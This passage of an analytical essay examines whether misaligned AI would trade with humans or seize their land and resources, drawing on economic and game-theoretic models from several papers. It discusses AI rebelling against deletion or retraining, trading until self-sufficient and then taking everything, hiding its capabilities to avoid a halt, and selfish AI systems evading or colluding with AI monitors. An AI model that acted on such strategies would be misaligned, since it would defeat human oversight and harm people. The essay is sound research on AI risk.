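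A government would also depend less on ordinary taxpayers, as Drago and Laine argue. If wages were 1 percent of total income and the government taxed all income at the same rate, it would lose only 1 percent of its revenue if every worker refused to pay. Kuwait's rulers similarly depended less on taxing their people once they had oil. A government of AI systems that owned their own machines would not need taxes from human owners of capital either.

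Customers seem harder to replace than workers. Companies need someone to sell to, and people without wages can't buy much, so it may seem that an economy would collapse if it stopped paying people. This is a serious concern in 2026. Household spending makes up about two thirds of the American economy, so a rapid loss of jobs could cause a deep slump. That risk might not stop any one company from replacing its workers, though, because the company would save all of their wages, while the lost spending would be spread over thousands of other businesses.

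In the long run, however, total demand doesn't have to come from people's wages, because spending on machines is also demand. For example, a mining company could sell metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. All three could grow by buying more from one another, without selling anything to households. Korinek and Suh's parameter values imply that a fully automated economy would eventually put 56 percent of its output into building and replacing machines.

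The other 44 percent goes to consumption, but the model doesn't require many consumers. A few very rich owners or a government could buy the output. If AI systems controlled the money, they could spend it on their own goals. An AI that aimed to build enormous telescopes, for example, would buy a lot of glass. Companies that sell groceries and children's shoes would shrink, and their land and electricity would go to companies that sell what the new buyers want.

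*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which every participant, human or AI, both produces and buys. With two participants, the economy can always settle into a stable outcome in which each buys only from itself. Neither then has a reason to start buying from the other, because the money it spent there would never come back. Each will buy from the other only if a dollar spent there brings at least twice the benefit of a dollar spent on its own products.

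The model leaves out a lot. It fixes the amount of money and how each participant divides its spending. In a real market, people who couldn't sell anything would lower their prices until somebody bought, and comparative advantage would apply again. But the model shows that an AI economy could carry on without human customers. People could also carry on without AI by buying from one another, as long as they still had enough land and energy.

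## Whether AI would trade with humans or seize what they have

Economists who model wages under full automation assume that anyone who wants people's work or land will pay for it. A much stronger party could use force instead, as South Africa's mining companies did. An AI system with its own goals would face a similar choice. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models that choice for AI of roughly human ability, and *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models it for AI that no government can restrain. Both papers reach more hopeful conclusions than most writing on misaligned AI.

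### Contracts, property and lawsuits for AI

Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner may delete it, retrain it or keep everything it earns. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that this gives a capable, misaligned AI good reason to rebel. If an AI shares 40 percent of a company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, so the AI can expect to lose whatever it is working toward. Threats of punishment won't deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down.

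Salib and Goldstein propose letting such AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI could then promise a hospital a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. If the hospital took the vaccine and switched off the computers, the AI could sue. The proposal doesn't depend on giving AI the vote, and Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property in countries where they can't vote. But that security can fail. The Jewish lenders of Strasbourg also had contracts, and the city cancelled the debts owed to them.

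The argument rests on a game between two players, humans and AIs, with invented payoffs.

| What the two sides do | Without contracts | With contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each per round, for as long as they trade |

Without contracts, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A side that attacks gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks too, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

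A peace treaty wouldn't prevent a surprise attack, because if the side that broke the treaty won, no court would be left to enforce it. A court can, however, enforce a contract for one vaccine. Each such deal is worth only 3 to each side, but an attacker gives up all the deals that would have followed. After 1,667 rounds, these deals add up to 5,001 for each side, which is more than a surprise attack would gain.

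Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI only a right not to be deleted. They think this would be much less reliable, because it would burden humans, who might revoke it. It can also fail for some payoffs. Suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans who put an AI to work would have to leave it more than 1,000 to make working better for it than rebelling, and keep more than 3,000 themselves to do better than leaving it alone. That requires more than 4,000, but they have only 3,999 to divide.

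### How patient the AI would have to be

The figure of 1,667 rounds is based on valuing a gain in the distant future as much as one today. Economists usually multiply later gains by a discount factor, d, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. A lower d can reflect more impatience or a greater risk that the trade will end. If the trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each round, even a perfectly patient AI should use a d of 0.999.

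With a discount factor of d, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would in general just mean more rounds before trade is worth more. This is true only above that threshold. At a d of 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of rounds will bring it to 5,000.

The threshold depends on the ratio of the prize to the gain from each round. If the gain were 30 instead of 3, a d above 0.994 would be enough. In their appendix, Salib and Goldstein use a prize of 10 and a gain of 4, so d need only exceed 0.6. They say that all these numbers are just illustrations. The game therefore shows that trade can be worth more than conquest, but not whether it would be, because nobody has estimated the real ratio.

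Also, only future rounds count toward the 1,667. In the game, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, as if conquest erased its earlier earnings. A real attacker would keep those earnings, and it would have more to seize if trade had made the other side rich. So an AI that had already traded for 1,667 rounds would face much the same choice the next day as it did at the start.

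Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace in this game also depends on neither side knowing when the trade will end. If both knew that round 5,000 was the last, each would attack in that round, since it would have no later trade to lose. Each would then want to attack in round 4,999 to strike first. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

### When each side fears the other

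Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium in their final table. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by offering to trade, so it may attack out of fear even if it would much rather trade.

A side needs less trust in the other when trade is worth more. If trade is worth 6,000 in total, a side should offer it only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. That threshold rises to about 91 percent if trade is worth 5,100 and falls to 10 percent if it is worth 14,000.

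Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. At that stage people could keep everything the systems produced, so giving up part of it would be a believable sign that they meant to trade. But humans do not act as a single party, so an AI might trust one country's courts and still fear an attack from another government, or from a company that wanted its computers back.

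### Which AI systems the proposal could restrain

The proposal is for what Salib and Goldstein call moderately powerful AI, which has some chance of escaping human control but would risk a lot in a fight. They grant that the most powerful systems might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI to be considered for rights is that strong.

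Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI become that strong, since money buys chips, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein would address this by imposing legal duties on AI systems, such as not improving themselves without human oversight and reporting how they use their computing power. Property makes these duties easier to enforce, because a court can fine an AI that has money. But a fine works only while the court has more force behind it than the AI does.

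They also say that the rights will protect people in the long run only if human labor stays valuable. An AI might keep the peace at first to trade for land or minerals, but it would lose that reason once it had bought what it wanted. They expect comparative advantage to keep human work useful to AI for a long time, perhaps indefinitely. Like Smith, they make an exception for an AI short of energy, which would do better to take the power stations and let people "starve in the dark."

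Comparative advantage is not enough to show that an AI would keep peace with humans. The AI would also have to gain more from hiring people than it could from taking their land and power stations. If human work added 1 percent to the output of an automated economy, and people's land could add 5 percent, trade would still benefit both sides, but the AI would gain more from seizure.

### Punishing a stronger AI or moving away from it

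Thompson, an economist, starts by imagining an AI that cares nothing for human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He then weakens the human position step by step.

At first a government can still punish theft, perhaps by limiting the AI's electricity. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be punished. The threat works only if people would carry it out. If a theft does them 10 units of harm and punishing the AI would do them 15, they will let the theft go, and the AI knows this. So people may have to put up with minor thefts even from an AI they could punish.

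Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each in control of its own territory. People who lose everything can move to a rival that takes less, so a patient AI will leave them enough to make them stay, as Mubarak had to do when Kuwait's pearl merchants sailed to Bahrain. But rulers can also stop people from leaving, as Russia's did by imposing serfdom, and rival AIs could agree to send back anyone who fled. Thompson accepts that collusion would remove this protection.

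### A patient ruler

For the case where people have nowhere to go, Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a stake in what his subjects will produce later. If he takes everything this year, they will have little reason to produce much next year, so a patient ruler will tax them and leave them enough to keep working.

Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it steals everything, and T what it gets each year if it only taxes. After a theft, people produce less, and the AI gets a smaller amount, s, in every later year. With d as the discount factor for one year, the AI prefers taxing if

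d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains this year by stealing instead of taxing. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the condition becomes 90d ≥ 60, so d has to be at least two thirds. An AI with a d of 0.9 values taxing forever at 400 and stealing at 190, so it taxes. With a d of 0.5, it values taxing forever at 80 and stealing at 110, so it steals.

This requires far less patience than the game about contracts did, because the prize here is only two and a half times a year's taxes. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient, since software with backups doesn't die of old age. But an AI that expected a newer system to replace it soon might be impatient. Some researchers have proposed building AI that cares only about the near future, hoping it will be less inclined to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI of that kind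 would steal in cases where a patient one would tax.

In Thompson's model, the AI always gains more by taxing people than by buying from them, so it never trades with them. He notes that the same reasoning applies to slavery. An AI that owned people would feed, heal and educate them if that raised their output enough.

### Asking for payment in advance

In the last of these cases, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to care what people will produce later. Drawing on the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa, Thompson argues that people can choose to produce only what they consume, leaving no surplus to steal. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants a lot of zinc, it has to pay first and wait.

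The AI will pay if its discount factor for the wait is at least I/E, where E is what the purchase is worth to it and I is what it would get by leaving people alone. If E is 50 and I is 40, the discount factor has to be at least 0.8. An AI with a lower discount factor leaves people alone, and they stay poor but keep the little they have.

For this to work, the AI must value a purchase more than anything it could take from people living at subsistence. Thompson assumes the reverse in the cases of flight and taxation, where robbing even ruined people yields more than fair trade. The AI must also be unable to force people to mine. South Africa's government overcame a similar refusal to mine by taking most of the land on which Africans could have supported themselves.

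### If robots can run the mines

Every protection in Thompson's models after the sanctions case depends on people producing something that the AI wants and can't make more cheaply itself. He defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. The assumption matters most when the AI chooses between taxing and stealing, because s depends on what the AI can do without willing human workers. The table keeps S at 100 and T at 40 and raises s, as would happen if robots took over more of the mining.

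| Yearly income after taking everything (s) | Lowest d at which the AI prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | None |

Once robots bring in as much as the taxes did, no amount of patience on the AI's part protects people, because a patient AI cares more than an impatient one about the extra income robots could earn it in later years.

The other protections fail for the same reason. An AI with its own miners loses nothing when people flee to a rival, and it has no reason to pay them in advance. Only punishment could still work, because it depends on what people can do to the AI, not what they make for it.

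Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But a very patient AI could also take everything if it had a cheaper way to get zinc. He briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, and suggests that it would have little reason to steal and that people might pay it to limit the harm it does them. That may be too hopeful, because an AI that doesn't need human labor could still want the land people live on.

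### Trade and war between states

Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade has kept people at peace. They cite Jha's work on Indian ports and the Israeli trial with financial assets, though the trial did not test dependence. They also cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict.

Much of this research concerns states. In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett found that trade, democracy and membership in international organizations were all associated with fewer military disputes between 1885 and 1992. In *Causes of Peace* (2001), they reported that when two states both depended economically on their trade with each other, the yearly chance of a dispute was 43 percent lower than for a typical pair.

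The link could also run from peace to trade, since merchants avoid countries that may soon be at war. Oneal and Russett tested this with data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states. After accounting for a pair's past disputes, they found that past trade still helped predict later disputes, especially those in which soldiers died. Other researchers had found that the effect of trade vanished after they adjusted for how long a pair had been at peace. Oneal and Russett reply that trade recovers gradually after a conflict, so this adjustment hides part of trade's effect.

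The evidence that trade makes war between states less likely is therefore fairly good, but it is much less clear that it applies to AI. The 43 percent figure is for pairs of states that both depended on the trade, whereas people might come to need an AI economy far more than it needed them. The studies also count disputes, and a weak state that gives in without resisting may never have one. Oneal and Russett note that overwhelming power makes conflict less likely. By this measure, relations would count as peaceful even if an AI took people's land, as long as nobody dared to resist.

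The First World War is the best-known counterexample. In 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market and Germany was Russia's largest trading partner. A single war can't refute the finding that trade makes war less likely, but this one is especially relevant to AI. Salib and Goldstein list it as a possible example of preventive war, in which a power attacks a rising rival while it can still win. German generals feared that Russia's growing army would be too strong for them within a few years.

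Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to trade avoid this trap because they benefit both sides. But large-scale trade between German and Russian merchants, under contracts that courts enforced, didn't prevent war in 1914. With AI, humans would be in Germany's position, stronger at first but expecting to fall behind.

### Expected trade

Trade can also give a state a reason to fight. A country that depends on foreign oil has a lot to lose from war, but may be tempted to seize the oil fields so that nobody can cut it off. Snyder (2016), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, notes considerable evidence for both views.

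In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland tried to explain when each view is right. He argued that leaders care less about how much they trade now than about how much they expect to trade later. A dependent state has good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but it may attack while it still can if it expects its supplier to cut it off. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the American government stopped the sales in the summer of 1941. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and within months it had seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

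Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis and war among the great powers between 1790 and 1991 and concluded that his theory fit most of them. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, praise his use of history but raise serious doubts. Fordham objects that Copeland looked only at crises, wars and the years leading up to them. This leaves out states that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896, and could understate how much trade promotes peace. Patrick Shea, another reviewer, thinks Copeland never fully settled how far ahead leaders look.

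Fordham also thinks Copeland's theory is less new than it sounds. On this view, war has always been costly because of the trade it would prevent, so the older theory was about future trade too. Gartzke makes a similar point. This dispute is over who deserves credit for the idea, and both sides agree that expected trade is what matters. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, make the more practical objection that the theory doesn't explain where the expectations come from. One fairly obvious source for an AI would be how quickly robots and automated chip factories were improving.

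### An AI that expects to stop needing people

Copeland's theory has different implications before and after AI can supply itself, because it holds that the danger comes mainly from the more dependent side. An AI that relied on human chip factories and expected people to cut it off within months would be in a position like Japan's in 1941. Salib and Goldstein's contracts might help most at this stage, because they would give the AI a reason to expect its supplies to continue. This seems a stronger argument for their proposal than the total after 1,667 rounds.

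Contracts can't give an AI a reason to expect that it will always need people. Salib and Goldstein don't say how long a round lasts, but if it were a week, the 1,667 rounds needed for trade to match an attack would take 32 years. Under Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI, trade would last about ten more years and be worth about 1,560, far less than the 5,000 from an attack. Under Lee's median estimate, it would last fifty years and be worth 7,800.

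An AI that still needed engineers to run its chip factories would gain little from a war that killed them or drove them into hiding. As robots learned the engineers' work, the AI would have less to gain from trade and more to gain from an attack.

Even so, an AI that expected to stop needing people would not have to attack early. If it could attack just as easily later, it would do best to trade until its own factories worked and then take everything.

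People who saw that the AI would soon stop needing them would be tempted to shut it down while they still could, as Germany's generals wanted to fight Russia before its army grew. An AI that expected this might attack before it was ready. Uncertainty would make both sides more cautious, because an AI that wasn't sure its factories could run without people would risk a great deal by attacking. But it could become sure without telling anyone, and people would learn little from years of honest trade about what it would do then.

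## What humans could bargain with if AI did not need them

Suppose an AI's own factories work and it no longer needs people for anything. People could still get something from it if they could hurt it, if it had reason to follow rules that protected them, or if it cared about them. Mohseni's model, published in November 2026, makes it possible to compare these protections.

### How much leverage would be enough

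In the model, humans and a single AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Mohseni asks when an AI that cares nothing for people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI. The answer depends mainly on three quantities:

- the AI's independence, which is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help
- the cost of conflict, which is what the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce
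- the human share, which is the part of the resources that people need to live as well as before

The share of resources that people need shrinks as AI makes resources more useful. In Mohseni's formula, if people can do ten times as much with the same land and energy, they need only a tenth as much of both. Suppose the human share is 0.1, and the AI would produce 100 if it had all the resources and full human help. With an independence of 0.6, it would produce 60 alone. Leaving people a tenth of the resources in return for their help would raise its output to 90, so even a selfish AI would gain. With an independence of 0.95, it would produce 95 alone and do better by leaving people nothing.

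| Independence | AI's output without people | Largest share it would give for human help | Cost people must be able to impose to get 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 | 0.40 | None |
| 0.85 | 85 | 0.15 | None |
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.10 | More than 0 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.05 | More than 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0 | More than 0.10 |

If keeping people at work takes a tenth of the resources, exchange alone can protect them only until independence reaches 0.9. Above that, people also need a threat to make up the difference, and at full independence they must be able to reduce the AI's output by more than 10 percent. If keeping people at work took a fifth of the resources, exchange would fail earlier, at an independence of 0.8.

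The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit, because a more capable AI produces more both with people and without them. But greater capability does weaken people's threats. If people can threaten to destroy 20 units of output, an AI that produces 100 stands to lose a fifth of its output, while one that produces 1,000 stands to lose only 2 percent.

Below the limit, a good deal for people is possible but not certain. An AI with all the bargaining power would pay people only enough to keep them working, or as much as they could get without a deal, if that was more. An AI that left people alone only because of their threats would be better off without them, so it would have a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

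### Suppliers who can't be undercut

Identical suppliers can undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement point, as in the earlier example of two groups of workers. If the AI's independence is 0.7, human help is worth up to 0.3 of the resources to the AI. But only a supplier that controls a chokepoint, or suppliers acting together, can hold out for that much.

In Mohseni's example, a small group controls computing and its supply chain. Even if the AI doesn't care about anyone, the group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Everyone else has to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier. Competition between AI systems helps people more, because rival systems bid up the price of human help. But they won't pay more than the help is worth to them, so at an independence of 0.95, people can't get more than 0.05, however many systems are bidding.

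Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, bargains harder, and in a conflict loses less and does people more harm. He presents these as assumptions, not results. In most of his results, he also treats AI as a single party that acts as if it had goals. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of when AI could do without people are relevant to the first assumption, but they differ by decades.

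The assumption that resources are fixed seems wrong to me over the long run, because it means that anything people keep is a loss to the AI.

 An AI that could build in deserts or in space might have plenty of room to grow before it wanted anyone's farmland.

### Chips, power stations and force

An AI able to do all productive work might still run for years on chips and power stations that people controlled. Until it had built its own, cutting it off would hurt it. For this reason, researchers have proposed governing AI by controlling computing. But a few companies and governments hold that control, and everyone else would depend on how they used it.

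This leverage would end once the AI had its own supplies, or ran in so many countries that no government could cut it off. It could also end earlier if nobody dared to use it. If AI ran hospitals, the water supply and food delivery, shutting it down might hurt people more than it hurt the AI. As in Thompson's example of minor thefts, a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the people making it more than the harm they want to prevent. A society that could keep its essential services running without AI could threaten a shutdown more credibly.

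Governments also hold most of the power to make a conflict damaging to AI, because they have armies. Ordinary people have a weaker form of this power through unrest and sabotage, which helped win clinics in Oman and votes in South Africa. Both threats weaken as the AI's output grows, unless the damage people can do grows as fast. Governments that automated their armies would also hand much of this power to AI systems, and a threat big enough to matter can give the AI a reason to strike first. Mohseni still recommends preserving the ability to do damage, because in his model it is the only leverage left once AI is fully independent.

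### Living on property

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want low prices and neighbors who respect their property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on what they own if the law that kept the peace among robots also kept the peace between robots and people. He considers shared law more important than shared values.

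Guive Assadi makes a similar case in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that an AI that owns property would put it at risk by revolting, because a revolt would threaten the system that protects its assets. In an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he adds that AI systems might fear being robbed next if they let others rob humans.

But a legal system can rob one group while everyone else's property stays safe. South Africa's land laws confined African owners to about 13 percent of the country without making white owners insecure, and Strasbourg singled out the debts owed to Jews. Targeting a group is easiest when everyone can tell who belongs to it, and humans would be easy to tell from AI. Older AI systems would be harder to separate from newer ones, so the more persuasive part of Assadi's case is that AI systems would fear being next. That argument would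 not apply if a single AI owned everything.

According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, taking people's property would at first glance be profitable if it was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever its owners would produce with it. Under full automation the owners would add little, so the cost of breaking the law would have to provide nearly all the protection. Someone has to impose that cost, and Mohseni points out that if the enforcer is another AI, people depend on whether that AI cares about them.

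Owners can also lose power without anyone breaking the law. When the industrial revolution began, Britain's landed families owned most of the country's land and controlled Parliament. Over the next century and a half, they lost most of their relative power to people who built factories, railways and companies. Much of the growth came from new kinds of business that landowners knew little about. Human owners could lose power in the same way in a fast-growing AI economy, because nobody can buy a share of every new company, and investors often understand a business less well than its managers do.

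If AI systems kept even a small part of the gains on human property, people's share of total wealth would shrink over time. Suppose people own everything at first, and AI systems keep a tenth of the gains on human property and all the gains on their own. Each time the economy doubles, human wealth grows 1.9-fold. After 14 doublings, people would own slightly less than half of everything, although they would be about 8,000 times as rich as when they started.

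Some British landowners stayed very rich because they owned sites in central London, which nobody could copy. Owners of land or energy supplies might likewise do better than owners of shares in today's companies. Most people own little of either, so they would need support from relatives, charities or a government.

### Votes when nobody needs the voters

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which people keep economies and governments working for them. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. It also happens without anyone planning it, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor.

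If AI replaces people in these roles, the unplanned protection weakens first, and the deliberate protection may follow. Employers can ignore a strike by workers they don't need, and a boycott has little effect if the boycotters have no money. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of that money influencing the officials who might restrain them. This argument extends the reasoning of the intelligence curse to the economy and culture, and it doesn't depend on any AI system rebelling.

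Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have reliably served people only because they needed people to take part. The historical record is more mixed. British and American men kept the vote after the draft ended, and South Africa pays pensions to many people whose work its economy doesn't need. But those governments still relied on other people's work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst past regimes needed human participation, so history has no example of a state that could do without people altogether. Kuwait came closer to that than most states, and its emir dissolved the National Assembly in 2024.

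Votes are the most widely shared of these protections, since every adult citizen of a democracy has one. They would stop protecting people if a government could ignore an election and still count on its officials, police and soldiers. Today they can refuse an illegal order, but replacing them with AI systems that obeyed whoever was in charge would remove that check.

A vote also gives people power only over their government. If an AI had its own goals and its own supplies, voters could influence it only as far as their government could.

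### Terms agreed while people can still stop

People have the most to bargain with while they can still halt the development of more capable AI. Suppose halting would leave people with 40 and the AI with 60. If development continued, the total would rise to 1,000, but the AI would then be strong enough to leave people only 20. People would do better to halt, even though both sides would gain if development continued and people got 100. The AI could promise them 100, but nothing would make it keep the promise later.

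Mohseni proves that a binding commitment would prevent this kind of loss, but it would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it. He thinks people should negotiate the commitment early, because its terms would reflect how strong each side was at the time. The rights to trade that Salib and Goldstein propose would be one form of early agreement, though those rights would also need an enforcer. South Africa's property clause survived after white people gave up control of the state, but the new government still needed investors, so the clause doesn't show that early terms can last once one side stops needing the other.

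The governments and companies that run the largest AI projects hold this leverage, and they would probably have to act together, because if only one stopped, its rivals could carry on. The leverage ends when halting becomes impossible, and people might not notice when that happens. An AI that expects people to halt any highly capable system has a reason to seem less capable than it is, and researchers have already shown that language models can deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. In Mohseni's model, well-meaning systems may hide their abilities too, so catching one doing so wouldn't prove bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against making a halt depend on capability alone.

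### Cheap to keep, or not worth harming

Some optimists think people could do well without any leverage, partly because supporting them may take very little of an AI's resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave the whole planet to people and give up almost nothing.

But an AI with no concern for people would still gain a little by taking that last billionth. Needing so little helps people only if the AI cares at least slightly about them, or would lose more than it gained by taking what they have. Mohseni measures care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that an AI puts on human welfare relative to its own goal. The numbers depend on the units, so only the pattern matters. If people need a tenth of the resources and the AI has all the bargaining power, the weight required for the AI to keep people is about 0.73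 when its capability is 10, 0.96 when it is 100 and 0.996 when it is 1,000. If AI made resources in human hands more productive as fast as its own capability grew, the required weight would stay at 0.73. Growth in capability therefore makes people easier to keep only if it also reduces the resources they need.

Another reason for optimism is that an AI with no use for people might leave them alone. In a comment on his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that as people become less important, they become easier to harm, but there is less reason to harm them. He notes that hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's goals today. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could achieve all its goals without taking any of it.

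The comparison leaves out how hunter-gatherers came to matter so little. Farmers and ranchers took much of their land because it was useful, whether or not the people living there were a threat. Barnett discusses a similar problem, which is that people harm wild animals by clearing forests. He replies that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. He also thinks AI systems might protect weaker parties because each could one day be weaker than a newer system.

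Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated Barnett in the comments, doubts that such norms would last. He argues that most humans follow norms because they care what people they respect think of them, and that AI systems may not care about this. In his view, they could agree among themselves to take what humans own.

People could lose the means to live even if AI took nothing from them. Suppose people earn 500 of a total income of 1,000 and spend 50 on the land and energy that keep them alive. The economy then grows a hundredfold, while people's income grows only tenfold, to 5,000. If the price of land and energy rises as fast as the economy, staying alive now costs their entire income. If they rent their land from others, any further rise in price would leave them hungry. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson compares a milder version of this to richer people outbidding others for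 homes with a sea view. People would be safe from this only if they owned enough land and energy, the law reserved enough for them, or the AI had no use for what they needed.

A third hope is that the AI's goals have a limit. An AI that wanted one enormous telescope would gain little from more land once the telescope was built, and the required weight on human welfare would no longer approach 1. This works only if the AI can reach its limit without crowding people out, doesn't keep gathering resources just to be safe, and doesn't lose out to other systems that always want more.

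Even an AI with limited goals would accept people's power to correct it only if it cared about them, because correction might stop it from reaching its goal. The more reliably people could use that power, the more the AI would have to care.

### Offers that the other side can't refuse

Two games help distinguish leverage from goodwill. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything.

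In dictator games, where the recipient cannot refuse, people give about 28 percent of the stake on average, according to a 2011 review cited in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In ultimatum games, where the recipient can reject the offer, people typically offer about 40 percent. The 12-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the power to refuse adds to what people give out of goodwill. It is rough because choices in dictator games change with the setup. They usually cluster at nothing and at half, but *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025) found only the cluster at nothing in a modified version of the game.

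Refusing also costs the stranger money, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. The threat of refusal works because real people often turn down offers they consider unfair, and because a refusal leaves the first player with nothing. If people could reduce a fully independent AI's output by only 1 percent, their position would be much closer to the stranger's in the dictator game.

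Language models often give more than people do. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had each model play the dictator in the dictator game 100 times.

| Models | Average share given, standard version | Average share given, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% |
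| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41.0% | 32.1% |

In all four families, the version that reasons at length before answering gave less.

Models don't always consider leverage. In the simulated negotiations of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), most models ignored which side was stronger, and they tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. Being able to refuse didn't guarantee a fair deal either. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 out of 100 in a multi-round ultimatum game against the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

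Whoever controls a model can also easily change how generous it is. Zhang and colleagues found that a small Llama model gave 46.4 percent with neutral instructions, 49.1 percent when told to act as a generous person, and 22.1 percent when told to act as a selfish one. They could also make it more or less generous by adjusting its internal activity, and the same adjustment changed its offers in the ultimatum game.

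These results predict little about superintelligent AI, since they don't even carry over well between descriptions of the same game. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, reworded seven economic tasks, including both of these games, without changing the payoffs. A model's choices under some wordings were often a poor guide to its choices under another. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models play similar games. When the models had to pick from a list instead of answering freely, their choices changed significantly in about half of the games. Behavior can also change between versions of a model. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to end it by taking the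 larger part of a growing pot. GPT-5.4 no longer cooperated as GPT-5.1 had less than six months earlier.

The models in these experiments also gave away money they had no use for, whereas a superintelligent AI that left farmland to people might be giving up something it wanted.

Even an AI willing to leave resources to people would have to survive competition from others that weren't. Mohseni considers a population of AI systems that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose generous systems leave a tenth of their resources to people and selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30 percent of their resources, selfish systems lose 15 percent on average, more than the generous ones give away, and die out. If monitors catch only a quarter, selfish systems lose 7.5 percent on average, less than the generous ones give away, and take over.

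The danger is greater if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because fewer of them will report selfish behavior as it spreads. If the monitors catch half of the selfish systems at first, the selfish systems take over once they make up more than a third of the population.
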